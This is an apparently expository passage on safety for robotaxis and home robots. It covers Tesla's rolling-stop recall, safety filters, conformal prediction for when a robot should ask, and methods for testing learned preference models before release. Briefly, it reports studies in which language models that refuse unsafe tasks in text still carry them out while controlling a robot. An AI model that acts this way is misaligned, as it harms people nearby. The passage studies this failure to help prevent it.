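Tesla's "rolling stop" shows that regulators can treat a driving style as a safety defect even when it works as designed. In October 2020 Tesla released a function that let cars with its Full Self-Driving beta software pass through an all-way stop without stopping, if the function was on in the profile settings. Tesla's report to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists the other conditions (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, 2022). The car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph with sufficient visibility and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

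After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles to disable the function that let them enter intersections without a complete stop. Tesla knew of no related crashes or injuries. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Elon Musk wrote there were "no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear. The recall report still lists the function as a defect because failing to stop completely before entering an intersection may increase the risk of collision.

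Tesla had in effect let the software decide, within limits, whether to stop, although traffic law makes stopping a fixed rule. Those limits were probably more cautious than many drivers' habits. The problem came back a year later, when Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles. According to Fortune (2023), the recall notice listed failing to come to a complete stop among its examples of unsafe behaviour around intersections.

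The 2022 report describes a programmed function and does not mention preference learning. But a planner that copies human drivers, or is trained on ratings from people who dislike delay, could learn the same behavior, and a regulator would then have no list of conditions to read.

Tesla's "Mad Max" speed profile, introduced in 2025, raises a similar question about speed. According to the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the scroll wheel now selects the profile instead of adjusting the maximum speed. A reviewer reported in Larry's World's *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* that only the slowest profile, Sloth, stays within the speed limit. NHTSA asked Tesla for information about Mad Max in October 2025, after drivers reported on social media that it could exceed posted limits. According to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver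 assistance mode* (2025), the agency added that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic law.

Earlier that month NHTSA had opened a separate investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) covers about 2.88 million vehicles and lists 58 incident reports, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. Most reports involve cars that ran red lights or moved into an opposing lane. Because the driver is supposed to supervise, NHTSA is examining in particular whether the car acts too unexpectedly for a driver to prevent the violation.

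Neither that document nor NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, sent to Tesla in December 2025, attributes the violations to preference learning or to a speed profile. The request defines the alleged defect in terms of traffic signals, signs, lane markings and railway crossings, and does not mention speeding. Some complaints allege that the car failed to detect the signal's correct state, which would be a perception error.

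The investigation was still a preliminary evaluation in January 2026, when NHTSA gave Tesla more time to answer some questions (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). No upgrade, closure or recall appears to have followed. CBT News reported that NHTSA upgraded a different Tesla investigation, into driving in reduced visibility, to an engineering analysis.

In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's own robotaxis, whose passengers are not responsible for the cars' speed, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are involved and lists no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

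In Europe, Tesla asked in advance for permission to let its supervised system match surrounding traffic in certain cases, even above the detected speed limit. This is one of the exemption requests in Tesla's *Article 39*. The Finnish transport agency Traficom describes this contextual speed setting as a deviation from current legislation, for use when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. The European version has maximum-speed settings instead of the American profiles, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla’s FSD Is Finally Approved In Europe. Only Not Everywhere Yet*. An exemption request forces a manufacturer to state where its driving style departs from the rules, but a learned preference for keeping up with traffic would not.

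### Enforcing a limit while the robot moves

A developer could try to enforce a limit by training the reward function to penalise dangerous behaviour. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, asked people to compare clips of simulated car racing and to indicate when safety was the reason for their choice. In one weighting they describe, the training target is a 75% probability for an ordinary choice and 100% for a choice based on safety. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 75% corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1 between the two clips, while a target of 100% keeps pushing the scores apart for as long as training continues.

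The added reasons could make driving significantly safer, sometimes with worse performance. But the penalty is still finite, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Kazantzidis and colleagues also point out that an agent using learned rewards can still enter unsafe states if the reward model doesn't capture a safety requirement.

A *safety filter* avoids the first problem. It is a separate component that checks each proposed action and changes or blocks any that would break a hard limit. The filter does not use the learned reward, so a high score cannot override a limit.

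The onboard layer that checks Waymo's planned trajectories is one such component. The company calls the layer separate and rigorous but does not say which rules it applies or how often it rejects a trajectory. The layer may depend partly on the model it checks, because the part of Waymo's model that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If that part fails to detect a pedestrian, both the plan and the check could be wrong.

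A filter that prevents collisions needs to know how far the robot travels before it can stop:

d = v × t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before braking begins and a is the deceleration. The table uses assumed delays of 0.5 seconds for the car and 0.3 seconds for the home robot. It uses 4 m/s² for gentle braking in the car, which is the normal upper limit in the EU regulation for a car bringing itself to a safe stop.

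| Robot | Speed | Deceleration | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi, gentle braking | 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) | 4 m/s² | 4.2 m | 8.7 m | 12.9 m |
| Robotaxi, hard braking | 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) | 8 m/s² | 4.2 m | 4.3 m | 8.5 m |
| Home robot, fast | 1.0 m/s | 1 m/s² | 0.30 m | 0.50 m | 0.80 m |
| Home robot, slow | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s² | 0.15 m | 0.13 m | 0.28 m |

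A filter could wait until the robot is exactly one stopping distance from a person and then brake fully. A control barrier condition makes it intervene earlier and more gently. Let h be the spare distance, meaning the distance to the person minus the stopping distance. The robot is safe as long as h is not negative. At each control step, the filter permits only actions for which

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

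where γ is a constant between 0 and 1 that the developer sets. If h starts at zero or above and the robot always keeps at least a fixed fraction of it, h can never become negative. Among the permitted actions, the filter chooses the one closest to what the policy proposed.

Suppose the home robot makes ten control steps a second, γ is 0.1, and the robot is carrying tea at 1 m/s towards a toddler two metres away. The spare distance, h, is 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 metres. One step at full speed reduces it to 1.1 metres, and since the condition requires at least 1.08, the filter does nothing. It starts to slow the robot at 1.8 metres from the toddler. If the toddler first comes into view at 1.3 metres, h is 0.5 metres and has to stay above 0.45. Continuing at full speed would reduce it to 0.4, but slowing to 0.96 m/s within that step is enough.

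The calculation assumes the toddler stays still. If the toddler can approach at 0.5 m/s during the 1.3 seconds the robot takes to stop, the robot needs another 0.65 metres. The guarantee also requires that the robot sees the toddler, measures the distance correctly and brakes on that floor as well as the formula assumes.

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a filter can contribute in practice. The system adds a filter to a frozen policy that controls a robot arm. The policy proposes a short sequence of movements, and the filter uses colour and depth images to locate the objects around the arm. The filter does not count as an obstacle anything the task requires the arm to touch. It then predicts where the gripper and its load will go, and the arm may carry out only the movements before the first predicted breach of a minimum distance from an obstacle. If the first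 movement would cause a breach, the arm makes a short retreat and the filter reassesses the scene.

Wang and colleagues tested a safety filter on a policy already trained on 19,664 safe demonstrations. Without the filter, the policy still broke a safety constraint in 52.6% of 900 simulated episodes. The filter cut this to 6.1%, while an adapted version of an earlier filter based on a barrier condition cut it only to 37.7%. On a real arm with an obstacle in its way, the policy completed all 20 runs without contact when filtered and none of 20 when unfiltered.

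The arm finished its task without a violation in about the same share of simulated episodes, 25.3% before and 25.6% with the filter. The share with neither a violation nor a safely completed task therefore rose from about 22% to 68%. The filter prevented harm mainly by leaving tasks unfinished. That is the right priority for a hard limit, but an owner might switch off a robot that succeeds only a quarter of the time. Violations also still occurred in 6.1% of episodes, or about 55, which is too many for a robot that works around children.

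CarryOn stores its user's preferences, such as a vegetarian diet, in a planning component outside the filter. These preferences can still affect the filter indirectly, because they help determine the task, which determines what the arm may touch. Misidentifying the target could exempt an object that should have stayed on the list of obstacles.

### Harms that distances do not describe

A robot can create many dangers in a home without touching anything it shouldn't. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm stays well clear of the pitcher, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. A filter that checks only the distance between arm and pitcher would allow every movement. The home robot that leaves tablets on a low table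 poses a similar problem, because the danger depends on what the object is and who might find it.

Some systems derive the limits from the meaning of the scene. Tsai and colleagues describe a semantic safety filter that constrained a robot arm differently depending on whether it carried a dry sponge or a cup of water. In a kitchen, the same approach stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove. Another system, CORE, infers rules from camera images and turns them into boundaries for a moving robot. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, CORE's remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or misplacing the boundary, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

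The CORE trials suggest that the difficulty has moved to perception. The rule "keep liquids away from electronics" can be fixed in advance, but a learned model still has to recognise the liquid and the electronics, and that model can be wrong in much the same way as a preference model. Developers can reduce this dependence with cruder rules. The home robot could treat every mug as full and hot, and halve its carrying speed whenever anyone besides the owner is in the room. It would then carry some empty mugs slowly, but it would not need to tell a toddler from an adult.

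Tsai and colleagues argue for a broader goal, open-world safety, in which a robot's protections hold in unfamiliar situations, including when it cannot finish its task. Some limits depend on events that the current scene does not show. If someone interrupts a robot while it is rinsing paint out of a cloth, the folded cloth may look clean. The robot should check the cloth for paint before using it on a pale chair, even if the task record marks it as cleaned. Tsai and colleagues propose testing such limits with paired runs that keep the request and visible scene the same and change only a hidden fact, such as whether a lamp's cord can pull a pitcher.

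The paper is a research agenda. It assumes that faulty task software cannot bypass the safety mechanism, and that the robot will still have enough information, time and control to act safely when the mechanism intervenes. A manufacturer would have to justify both assumptions. Nobody can list every household hazard in advance, so a manufacturer will find it easier to defend a list of covered hazards than a general claim that the robot is safe in any home.

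### Deciding when to ask

If the robot cannot see whether the cord passes through the handle, Tsai and colleagues would have it look from another angle or ask the user. A developer needs a rule for how unsure the robot has to be before it asks. Allen Ren and colleagues proposed one in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), for robots that use a language model to choose their next step. The rule comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's probabilities into a set of options with a known error rate:

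1. The developer collects N calibration scenes like those the robot will meet, and people mark the right option in each.
2. For each scene, the developer calculates a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right option.
3. The developer sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold q. Here ε is the error rate that the developer will tolerate.
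4. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks.

The options kept will include the right one with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If the new scene comes from the same source as the calibration scenes, its score is equally likely to take any position among the N + 1 scores, so the chance that it falls at or below the threshold is at least 1 − ε. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though inaccurate probabilities lead to more questions.

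With 99 calibration scenes and ε = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. When the home robot's model gives 62% to a fast delivery and 35% to a slow one, both remain and the robot asks. When the model gives them 90% and 8%, only the fast delivery remains, so the robot delivers the tea fast without asking.

The guarantee is an average over all scenes, which limits its value for rare dangers. If a toddler is present in 1 delivery out of 100, the robot could be wrong every time a toddler is there and still be right 99% of the time. To get a guarantee for scenes with toddlers, a developer has to calibrate separately on those scenes. The people who label the scenes and the person the robot asks also have to know the right answer.

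Personalisation also undermines the guarantee, which holds only if new scenes come from the same source as the calibration scenes and the model is still the one the developer calibrated. A home robot that keeps learning from its owner soon fails both conditions. The manufacturer could freeze the component that decides when to ask, or recalibrate it with scenes from the household, although few owners would label a hundred of them.

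### What caution costs

A strict limit can stop a robot from doing its job. Suppose the robotaxi is five metres long and waits three metres before the line along which a pedestrian would cross. It has to travel eight metres to clear the line, which takes 2.8 seconds from a standstill, accelerating at 2 m/s². A pedestrian walking briskly at 1.5 m/s covers 4.2 metres in that time. If the car may go only when no pedestrian could reach its path before it has passed, it has to wait for as long as anyone is within 4.2 metres of that path, and on a busy street it might never leave.

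The manufacturer has to make an assumption about what pedestrians will do, for example that one who has looked at the stationary car and stepped back will not walk into its path. In choosing the assumption, the manufacturer trades safety against delay, as the raters did, but engineers can write the assumption down and test it, and an authority can reject it.

Stopping can also be dangerous. If the robotaxi brakes from 50 km/h at 8 m/s², a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then also brakes at 8 m/s² needs a gap of about 21 metres. If the robotaxi brakes at 4 m/s², the same driver needs only about 9 metres. A filter that brakes hard for every uncertain detection therefore moves the risk from pedestrians to the people in the car behind.

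A home robot carrying hot tea may throw it towards a toddler if it brakes hard to avoid hitting the child. Braking at 3 m/s² instead of 1 m/s² shortens the stopping distance from 80 to 47 centimetres. But in a mug eight centimetres wide, it also makes the tea rise about 1.2 centimetres at the front edge instead of 0.4, even before any sloshing, and a full mug spills. The robot can avoid this trade-off by carrying the tea slowly from the start or using a mug with a lid. Tsai and colleagues point out that a robot that abandons a delivery also has to put the drink down somewhere safe before it does anything else.

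A smaller ε makes the robot keep more options and ask more questions, which takes up the owner's time and attention. An owner who gets ten questions a day will probably start to answer without looking. Those answers then protect nobody, although the robot would still record each action as approved by the owner.

A robot can often do better by choosing the safer option without asking. In the earlier example, each second of delivery subtracted 0.1 points, and the robot could not tell whether spills on anyone reduced its owner's reward or only spills on the owner. If both are equally likely and the toddler is beside the route, a slow delivery scores −3.6 on average and a fast one −6.5. Knowing the owner's true reward would raise the average to −2.8, a gain of 0.8 points, which equals the penalty for eight seconds of delay. If asking takes longer than that, the robot should carry the tea slowly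 without asking.

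## Testing the preference model before release

Hard limits leave many decisions to the preference model, so a manufacturer needs to know before release how often the model's estimates are wrong and how much harm the errors could do. Testers should first run the robot with its safety filter off, because a filter that blocks a bad action also hides the estimate that led to the action. They can then repeat the physical trials with the filter on.

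The robotaxi's frozen planner is the same in the laboratory as on the road, but the home robot's preference model does not exist until the robot has spent time with its owner. The manufacturer therefore has to test the learning process before release. It can simulate several hundred households, let a copy of the robot learn in each one, and test the copies.

### Agreement with unseen comparisons

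The simplest test is to keep some of the raters' comparisons out of training and count how often the model picks the same clip as the rater. Suppose the robotaxi's manufacturer keeps back 300 pairs in which one clip is plainly unsafe, and the model picks the safe clip every time. Its true error rate, p, may still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the probability of n faultless answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

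(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 comparisons without an error, the error rate could still be 1%, and a fleet that makes 10,000 such decisions a day would then make 100 errors daily. A single error in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

Small tests therefore provide little evidence that a model is safe. *Inspect Robots* (2026) presents a software framework for evaluating robots and demonstrates it with a safety benchmark that tests each unsafe instruction 20 times. A model that refused an instruction all 20 times could still obey it 14% of the time.

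The same problem affects rare scenes inside a large test. If the manufacturer draws its 300 pairs at random and 1 in 100 shows a pedestrian looking at a phone, only three pairs test the decision that matters most. Three correct answers rule out only error rates above 63%. The trials also have to be independent, and 300 clips cut from ten drives may provide little more evidence than ten clips.

Retesting weakens the result further. A model with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 comparisons without an error. If the developer tries 14 such versions, there is an even chance that at least one passes, so each new version needs fresh comparisons.

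The rule of three suits only questions with a clear right answer. When the question is a matter of taste and 73 raters in 100 prefer one clip, no model can agree with a randomly chosen rater more than 73% of the time, and two randomly chosen raters agree only 61% of the time. A tester should compare the model's score with these figures instead of with 100%.

A preference model's score on held-back comparisons can be a good reason to reject it but only a weak reason to accept it, because those comparisons usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same coincidences. For example, the simulated arm that Tien and colleagues trained usually failed to reach its target, although its reward model had done well on unseen comparisons.

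### Bounding how much worse the robot could do

Counting errors treats a slightly late cup of tea and a scalded child as equal. A more useful measure is policy loss, the amount of reward that a person loses because the robot follows its own policy instead of the best one for that person. Nobody can calculate it directly, because the person's true reward is unknown. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gets around this by keeping many candidate rewards and giving each a probability:

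P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

Here P(R) is the probability of reward R before the robot sees any evidence, and P(D | R) is the probability that a person with that reward would behave as shown in the demonstrations D. Researchers usually assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always. The probability of choosing action a is proportional to e^(c × Q(a)), where Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after that action and c is a constant for how reliably they choose well. With two options and c = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

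Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned these probabilities into a bound on policy loss:

1. A program draws a large number of rewards, with likely ones coming up more often.
2. For each reward, it calculates how much the robot's policy would lose compared with the best policy for that reward.
3. It sorts the losses and takes a high percentile, such as the 95th, moved up slightly because the number of draws is limited.

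The result is the policy's value at risk, a measure that Brown and Niekum borrowed from finance. In the example of the home robot with the toddler beside the route, suppose the two candidate rewards are equally likely. The fast delivery loses 7.4 points under the reward that counts spills on anyone and nothing under the one that counts only the owner, so its 95% bound is 7.4. The slow delivery loses at most 1.6, so it is the better choice by this measure, as it was by average score.

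The bound depends on which scenes go into the calculation. When only the owner is present, the fast delivery scores best under both rewards, and the bound is zero. Averaging across scenes makes rare dangers hard to see, as it does in the rule for when to ask. If a toddler is present for 1 delivery in 100, a robot that always hurries loses at most 0.074 points per delivery on average. The manufacturer should therefore calculate a separate bound for each kind of hazardous scene.

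Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random navigation tasks on a 9-by-9 grid. The average 95th-percentile bound on the loss was 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. The true loss stayed within the bound in 98% of trials. An older mathematical guarantee, which holds for any reward, gave a bound of 143 after one demonstration and would have required 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

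The new bound also ranked three simulated driving policies correctly after one demonstration of collision-free driving. A simpler method, which compares how often a policy and the demonstrator are in each kind of situation, ranked the safe policy last.

| Driving policy | Average collisions | Bound from likely rewards | Bound from matching situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
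| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The simpler method went wrong because the demonstrator used all the lanes, and lane position differs at every step while collisions are rare.

The bound can be too low if the developer trusts the demonstrator too much by setting c too high. When Brown and Niekum simulated a demonstrator who acted at random a fifth of the time, values of c up to 10 gave accurate bounds, but at c = 50 the bound often fell below the true loss. A high c gives the demonstrator's mistakes too much weight. If the home robot's owner, distracted, once asks for the fast delivery with the toddler beside the route, that choice multiplies the odds of the reward that ignores visitors by about 1,400 at c = 1, but by only 1.7 at c = 0.1.

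More fundamentally, the program can draw only rewards that the developer's features can express. If no feature records a scald to a visitor, no candidate reward can penalize one, and the fast delivery gets a bound of zero even with the toddler in the way.

### Deciding when the robot has seen enough

A home robot could use such a bound to decide when it has learned enough to act on its own. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first put the loss on a scale that people can interpret:

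regret = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random)

V is the average total reward under each policy. A regret of 0 means the robot does as well as possible, and 1 means it does no better than choosing at random. The robot stops asking for demonstrations once it is, for example, 95% confident that its regret is below a threshold the user sets.

In simulated grid and driving tasks, the robots were almost always right about when to stop collecting demonstrations. They needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than robots that checked themselves against held-back examples. Robots that stopped once their policy had not changed for a few demonstrations were wrong much more often, because several similar demonstrations can leave a policy unchanged without showing that it is good.

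Trinh and colleagues also tried the method with 11 people, using a threshold of 0.3. In the driving task, the robot needed demonstrations in 25% of the possible situations, compared with 60% and 69% for the two alternatives. Participants rated its driving 4.15 out of 5 on average, against 4.00 and 3.00 for the alternatives, but the differences were not statistically significant. About 8% of their driving demonstrations were poor choices under the reward they were supposed to follow. In a separate simulation, robots wrongly classed the demonstrations as sufficient less than 5% of the time until about 20% of the demonstrations were poor.

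A threshold of 0.3 is too loose for a dangerous scene. With the toddler present, a robot that chose at random between the fast and slow deliveries would lose 3.7 points on average under the reward that counts everyone. A robot that hurried past the toddler in 15% of visits would lose 1.1 points on average, a regret of 0.3, and would pass. A robot that always hurried would have a regret of 2, twice that of the robot choosing at random.

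The method assumes that the robot and the person describe the world with the same features, that the robot interprets each demonstrated action correctly, and that it can find the best policy for any candidate reward. These assumptions are reasonable on a small grid but hard to justify in a kitchen. Two extensions in the same paper would suit a home robot better. The robot can request demonstrations in the situations where its bound is worst, which reduced the number it needed by about 13%. It can also keep its factory policy until it is confident that the personalised one is better.

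### A short set of revealing questions

A tester who already knows the correct reward does not need to learn the robot's whole reward. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest set of questions that would expose a wrong reward, and they compare this set to a driving test. They call a robot exactly aligned in an environment if every policy that is best under its reward is also best under the person's.

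To see how a few questions can be enough, suppose the home robot has the right penalties for delay and for scalding its owner, and only v, its penalty for scalding a visitor, is in doubt. The right value of v is 1,000. Leaving out the risk to the visitor, the total penalty for a slow delivery is 1.6 points higher than for a fast one. If going slowly reduces that risk by 9 in 1,000, the robot will go slowly when 0.009 × v is more than 1.6, or when v is above about 178.

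Next, the tester moves the toddler farther away, so that going slowly reduces the risk by only 2 in 1,000. The robot will then go slowly only if v is above 800. Any robot that passes this question would also pass the earlier one, so the tester can drop that one. In a third scene, the reduction is 1 in 1,000, and a robot with the right penalty should choose the fast delivery. The robot will do so only if v is below 1,600. A robot that passes both remaining questions therefore has a v between 800 and 1,600. The most useful questions are those close to the point where the right answer changes.

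With more features, each question rules out the rewards on one side of a boundary, and a program can remove redundant questions. Two questions were enough in one of the grid tasks that Brown and colleagues studied. In a simulated driving task, six questions selected from 100 separated acceptable from unacceptable rewards without error. The answers came from a simulated person with a known reward.

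The guarantee holds under demanding conditions. The tester must know the right reward, the robot must act to maximise some reward, and both rewards must be weighted sums of the same features. The tester must also be able to ask about the robot's reward or its preferences between trajectories. Brown and colleagues proved that two specially built environments are enough to check approximate alignment in every environment with the same possible situations and the same human reward. However, the tester would need to see everything the robot would do in both.

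The robotaxi does not meet these conditions. Its preferences are built into its policy, and a tester who can only watch what it does in chosen scenes can never prove exact alignment, because the policy might act differently the next time. The tester can still use less demanding versions of the method, such as testing scenes in which the best action is much better than the average one.

In a pilot study with real human preferences, the test correctly classified at most 72% of rewards in a set designed so that about half were acceptable. The researchers supplied the preferences themselves and judged a reward acceptable if the driving it produced looked reasonable. They call this way of judging rewards unjustified because it leaves out situations that a reasonable driver seldom gets into.

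### Scenes that separate rival estimates

A hazard analysis lists rewards that fit the same data but would lead to different behaviour, and a scenario test puts the robot in a scene where those rewards conflict. The home robot test runs the same delivery with and without a toddler beside the route. The robotaxi test changes only whether the pedestrian is looking at a phone.

The manufacturer should also test the raters, since they may have overlooked the phone. It can show them the same clips again with the phone highlighted. If the share who prefer the short wait falls from 73% to 20%, the original ratings reflected an oversight, and the manufacturer should collect new ones before testing the planner further.

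Developers often use a rule-based driving score as the standard in such tests because it is cheap and consistent. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows where one widely used score differs from human judgement. The score combines penalties for collisions and traffic violations with marks for progress, comfort and keeping to the lane. A car loses all its lane-keeping marks if it is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, even when passing a stopped vehicle. Trained human drivers averaged only 0.90 to 0.92 out of 1, mainly because they sometimes left the centre of the lane or drove too slowly for full marks.

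Song and colleagues collected 5,730 pairs of trajectories in which keeping to the lane conflicted with making progress, or in which one car got farther than the other. On the 1,166 test pairs, the rule-based score agreed with the human choice 41.4% of the time. This is worse than guessing, but the researchers had picked scenes where they expected the score to fail. GPT-5 agreed in 55.2% of pairs, and a smaller model trained for the task agreed in 76.0%.

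The trained judge's test results are less impressive than they appear. One trajectory in each pair came from the human driver, and the annotator preferred it in 912 of the 1,166 test pairs. Always choosing the human driver's trajectory would therefore have given 78.2% agreement, although the judge's input did not identify that trajectory. The judge's answer also changed in 18% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two trajectories. One researcher provided all the test labels and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge.

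The pairs that differed only in progress most closely resemble the robotaxi's crossing. In these pairs the human driver's trajectory was the slower one, and the annotator preferred the faster trajectory in 199 of 503. No fixed rule about progress would match these choices, because the right speed depended on the scene. A robotaxi manufacturer that uses a rule-based score should therefore have people review the scenes where the score and the planner disagree, rather than let either one decide automatically.

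Testers can also have a program search for scenes that make the robot fail. It changes the position of a cup, the lighting or the path of a child, keeps the changes that bring the robot closer to causing harm, and repeats. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind is developing such automated searches for its robot models. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes how the company's robotics team used a video-generating model as a simulator, which lets testers try dangerous scenes without endangering anyone.

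A failure found this way is strong evidence only after testers have reproduced it on a real robot, because the simulator's physics may be wrong. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. The rule of three does not apply, because the program picks scenes for their difficulty instead of drawing them at random from those the robot will meet.

### Common-sense danger

Testers can check for some dangers without knowing a particular owner's preferences, because those dangers are so widely understood. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks cover this kind of safety, called semantic safety. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) built the first of these benchmarks from hospital injury reports and images of real scenes, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*.

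*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which includes 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos that AI models generated from American emergency department reports. Five people answered safety questions about each scenario and video. Another 164 items pair an image with a physical limit, such as a robot's maximum load of 20 kg, and the model has to point to objects the robot can handle safely.

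The largest models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average, but the best model correctly judged the effect of a proposed action only 74% of the time. The models broke the stated physical limit in 38.6% to 75% of the image items. In its description of Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks, Google DeepMind (2026) reports that newer models have improved on tests of this kind.

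The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with that model in July 2026 and tests decisions made during a task. It measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). It also covers monitoring the surroundings and enforcing safety constraints (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

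A good ASIMOV score would show that the home robot's planning model can identify hot tea as dangerous to a child. The robot could still hurry past a child with the tea, because its learned preference for speed may be in a different component. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) gives a reason for concern. It tested language models on five unsafe tasks, including ones with a burner and a toaster, first as text and then while the models controlled a two-armed robot. Refusals in text did not carry over reliably to robot control.

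Completing a task is also poor evidence of safety. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that robot policies that succeeded at more than 90% of tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of simulated runs. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that most safety benchmarks for household robots still run only in simulators. The benchmark in *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does include a physical robot, but it has only 13 physical tasks alongside 92 simulated ones. Even if a robot passed 13 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence.

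None of these tests has an agreed pass mark, so each manufacturer currently has to choose and defend its own. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists standardised evaluation among the field's open problems.

### Finding disagreement among raters

Both DriveCritic and ASIMOV-2.0 leave out items that people struggled to agree on. This makes the labels more reliable, but it can also remove questions where people want different things. Small panels also miss such questions. If 27% of the public disagree with the majority, a panel of five has about a 61% chance of reaching at least 80% agreement, which would make the question look settled.

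To find disagreement between groups, a manufacturer has to show the same clips to enough people from each group. Suppose 100 regular robotaxi passengers and 100 people who mostly walk compare the two waits at the crossing. If 73% of the passengers and 45% of the walkers prefer the shorter wait, the difference is 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 41, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

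Pooling the answers would hide this. Of all respondents, 59% prefer the shorter wait, so a preference model trained on the pooled answers would score that clip 0.36 higher than the other. A model trained only on the walkers' answers would score it 0.2 lower.

Some people appear to disagree only because they answer inconsistently, so the tester should ask each person some of the questions twice. If the walkers usually repeat their answers, their preference is real. The tester should also choose the groups and scenes in advance, because out of 20 comparisons with no real difference between groups, about one can be expected to look significant at the 95% level.

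A manufacturer can't use a statistical test to decide what to do about a real difference. At a crossing, the pedestrian bears the risk, so a majority vote among raters is a poor way to decide, and the minimum wait should stay a hard limit.

### When the human judgements are wrong

All these tests rely on human judgements, which may be mistaken. If every rater underestimates how often distracted pedestrians step into the road, the held-back comparisons will contain the same error as the training data. The performance bound will be low, and a tester who shares the raters' belief will write wrong answers into the question set. The robotaxi could then pass every test even though its planner makes the same mistake.

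Mistakes of fact are the easiest to deal with, because a tester can check them against what happened. The manufacturer can stop recorded clips just before the outcome, ask raters how likely the pedestrian is to step out, and compare their answers with the recordings. If they say 1 in 1,000 and the true figure is 1 in 50, their preference for short waits is based on a false belief. Testers can check other beliefs against crash data, injury reports and measurements of where spilled tea lands. They can detect lapses of attention by giving raters more time, or highlighting the phone, and seeing whether their answers change.

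Mistakes about values are much harder to detect. No measurement can establish how many seconds of a passenger's time justify a given risk to a pedestrian. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to testers, who therefore have to assume something about people's biases.

Tests against raters' judgments cannot prove a preference model correct, because raters' standards are imperfect. But the tests can show that a robot fails to meet even those standards, and such a robot is not ready for release. A manufacturer should therefore claim only that the robot behaved as specified people judged it should in specified scenes, and should say which of those people's beliefs the manufacturer checked against outcomes.

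### A test plan for the home robot

The plan below is for delivering hot drinks. The simulated households differ in layout, habits and crockery, and visitors are rare during learning, as they would be in the owner's home. The numbers are illustrative, and a manufacturer would need injury data to justify its own.

| Test | What the tester does | Pass mark | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
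| Unseen comparisons | Lets 300 copies learn in 300 simulated households, then gives each copy one new pair of deliveries with a clear safe answer | No errors | Up to 1% of households could still have a robot that gets such a pair wrong |
| Performance bound | Calculates the 95% bound on loss separately for the owner alone, an adult visitor and a toddler | At most 2 points in each scene, equal to 20 seconds of delay | Harms that the features do not describe |
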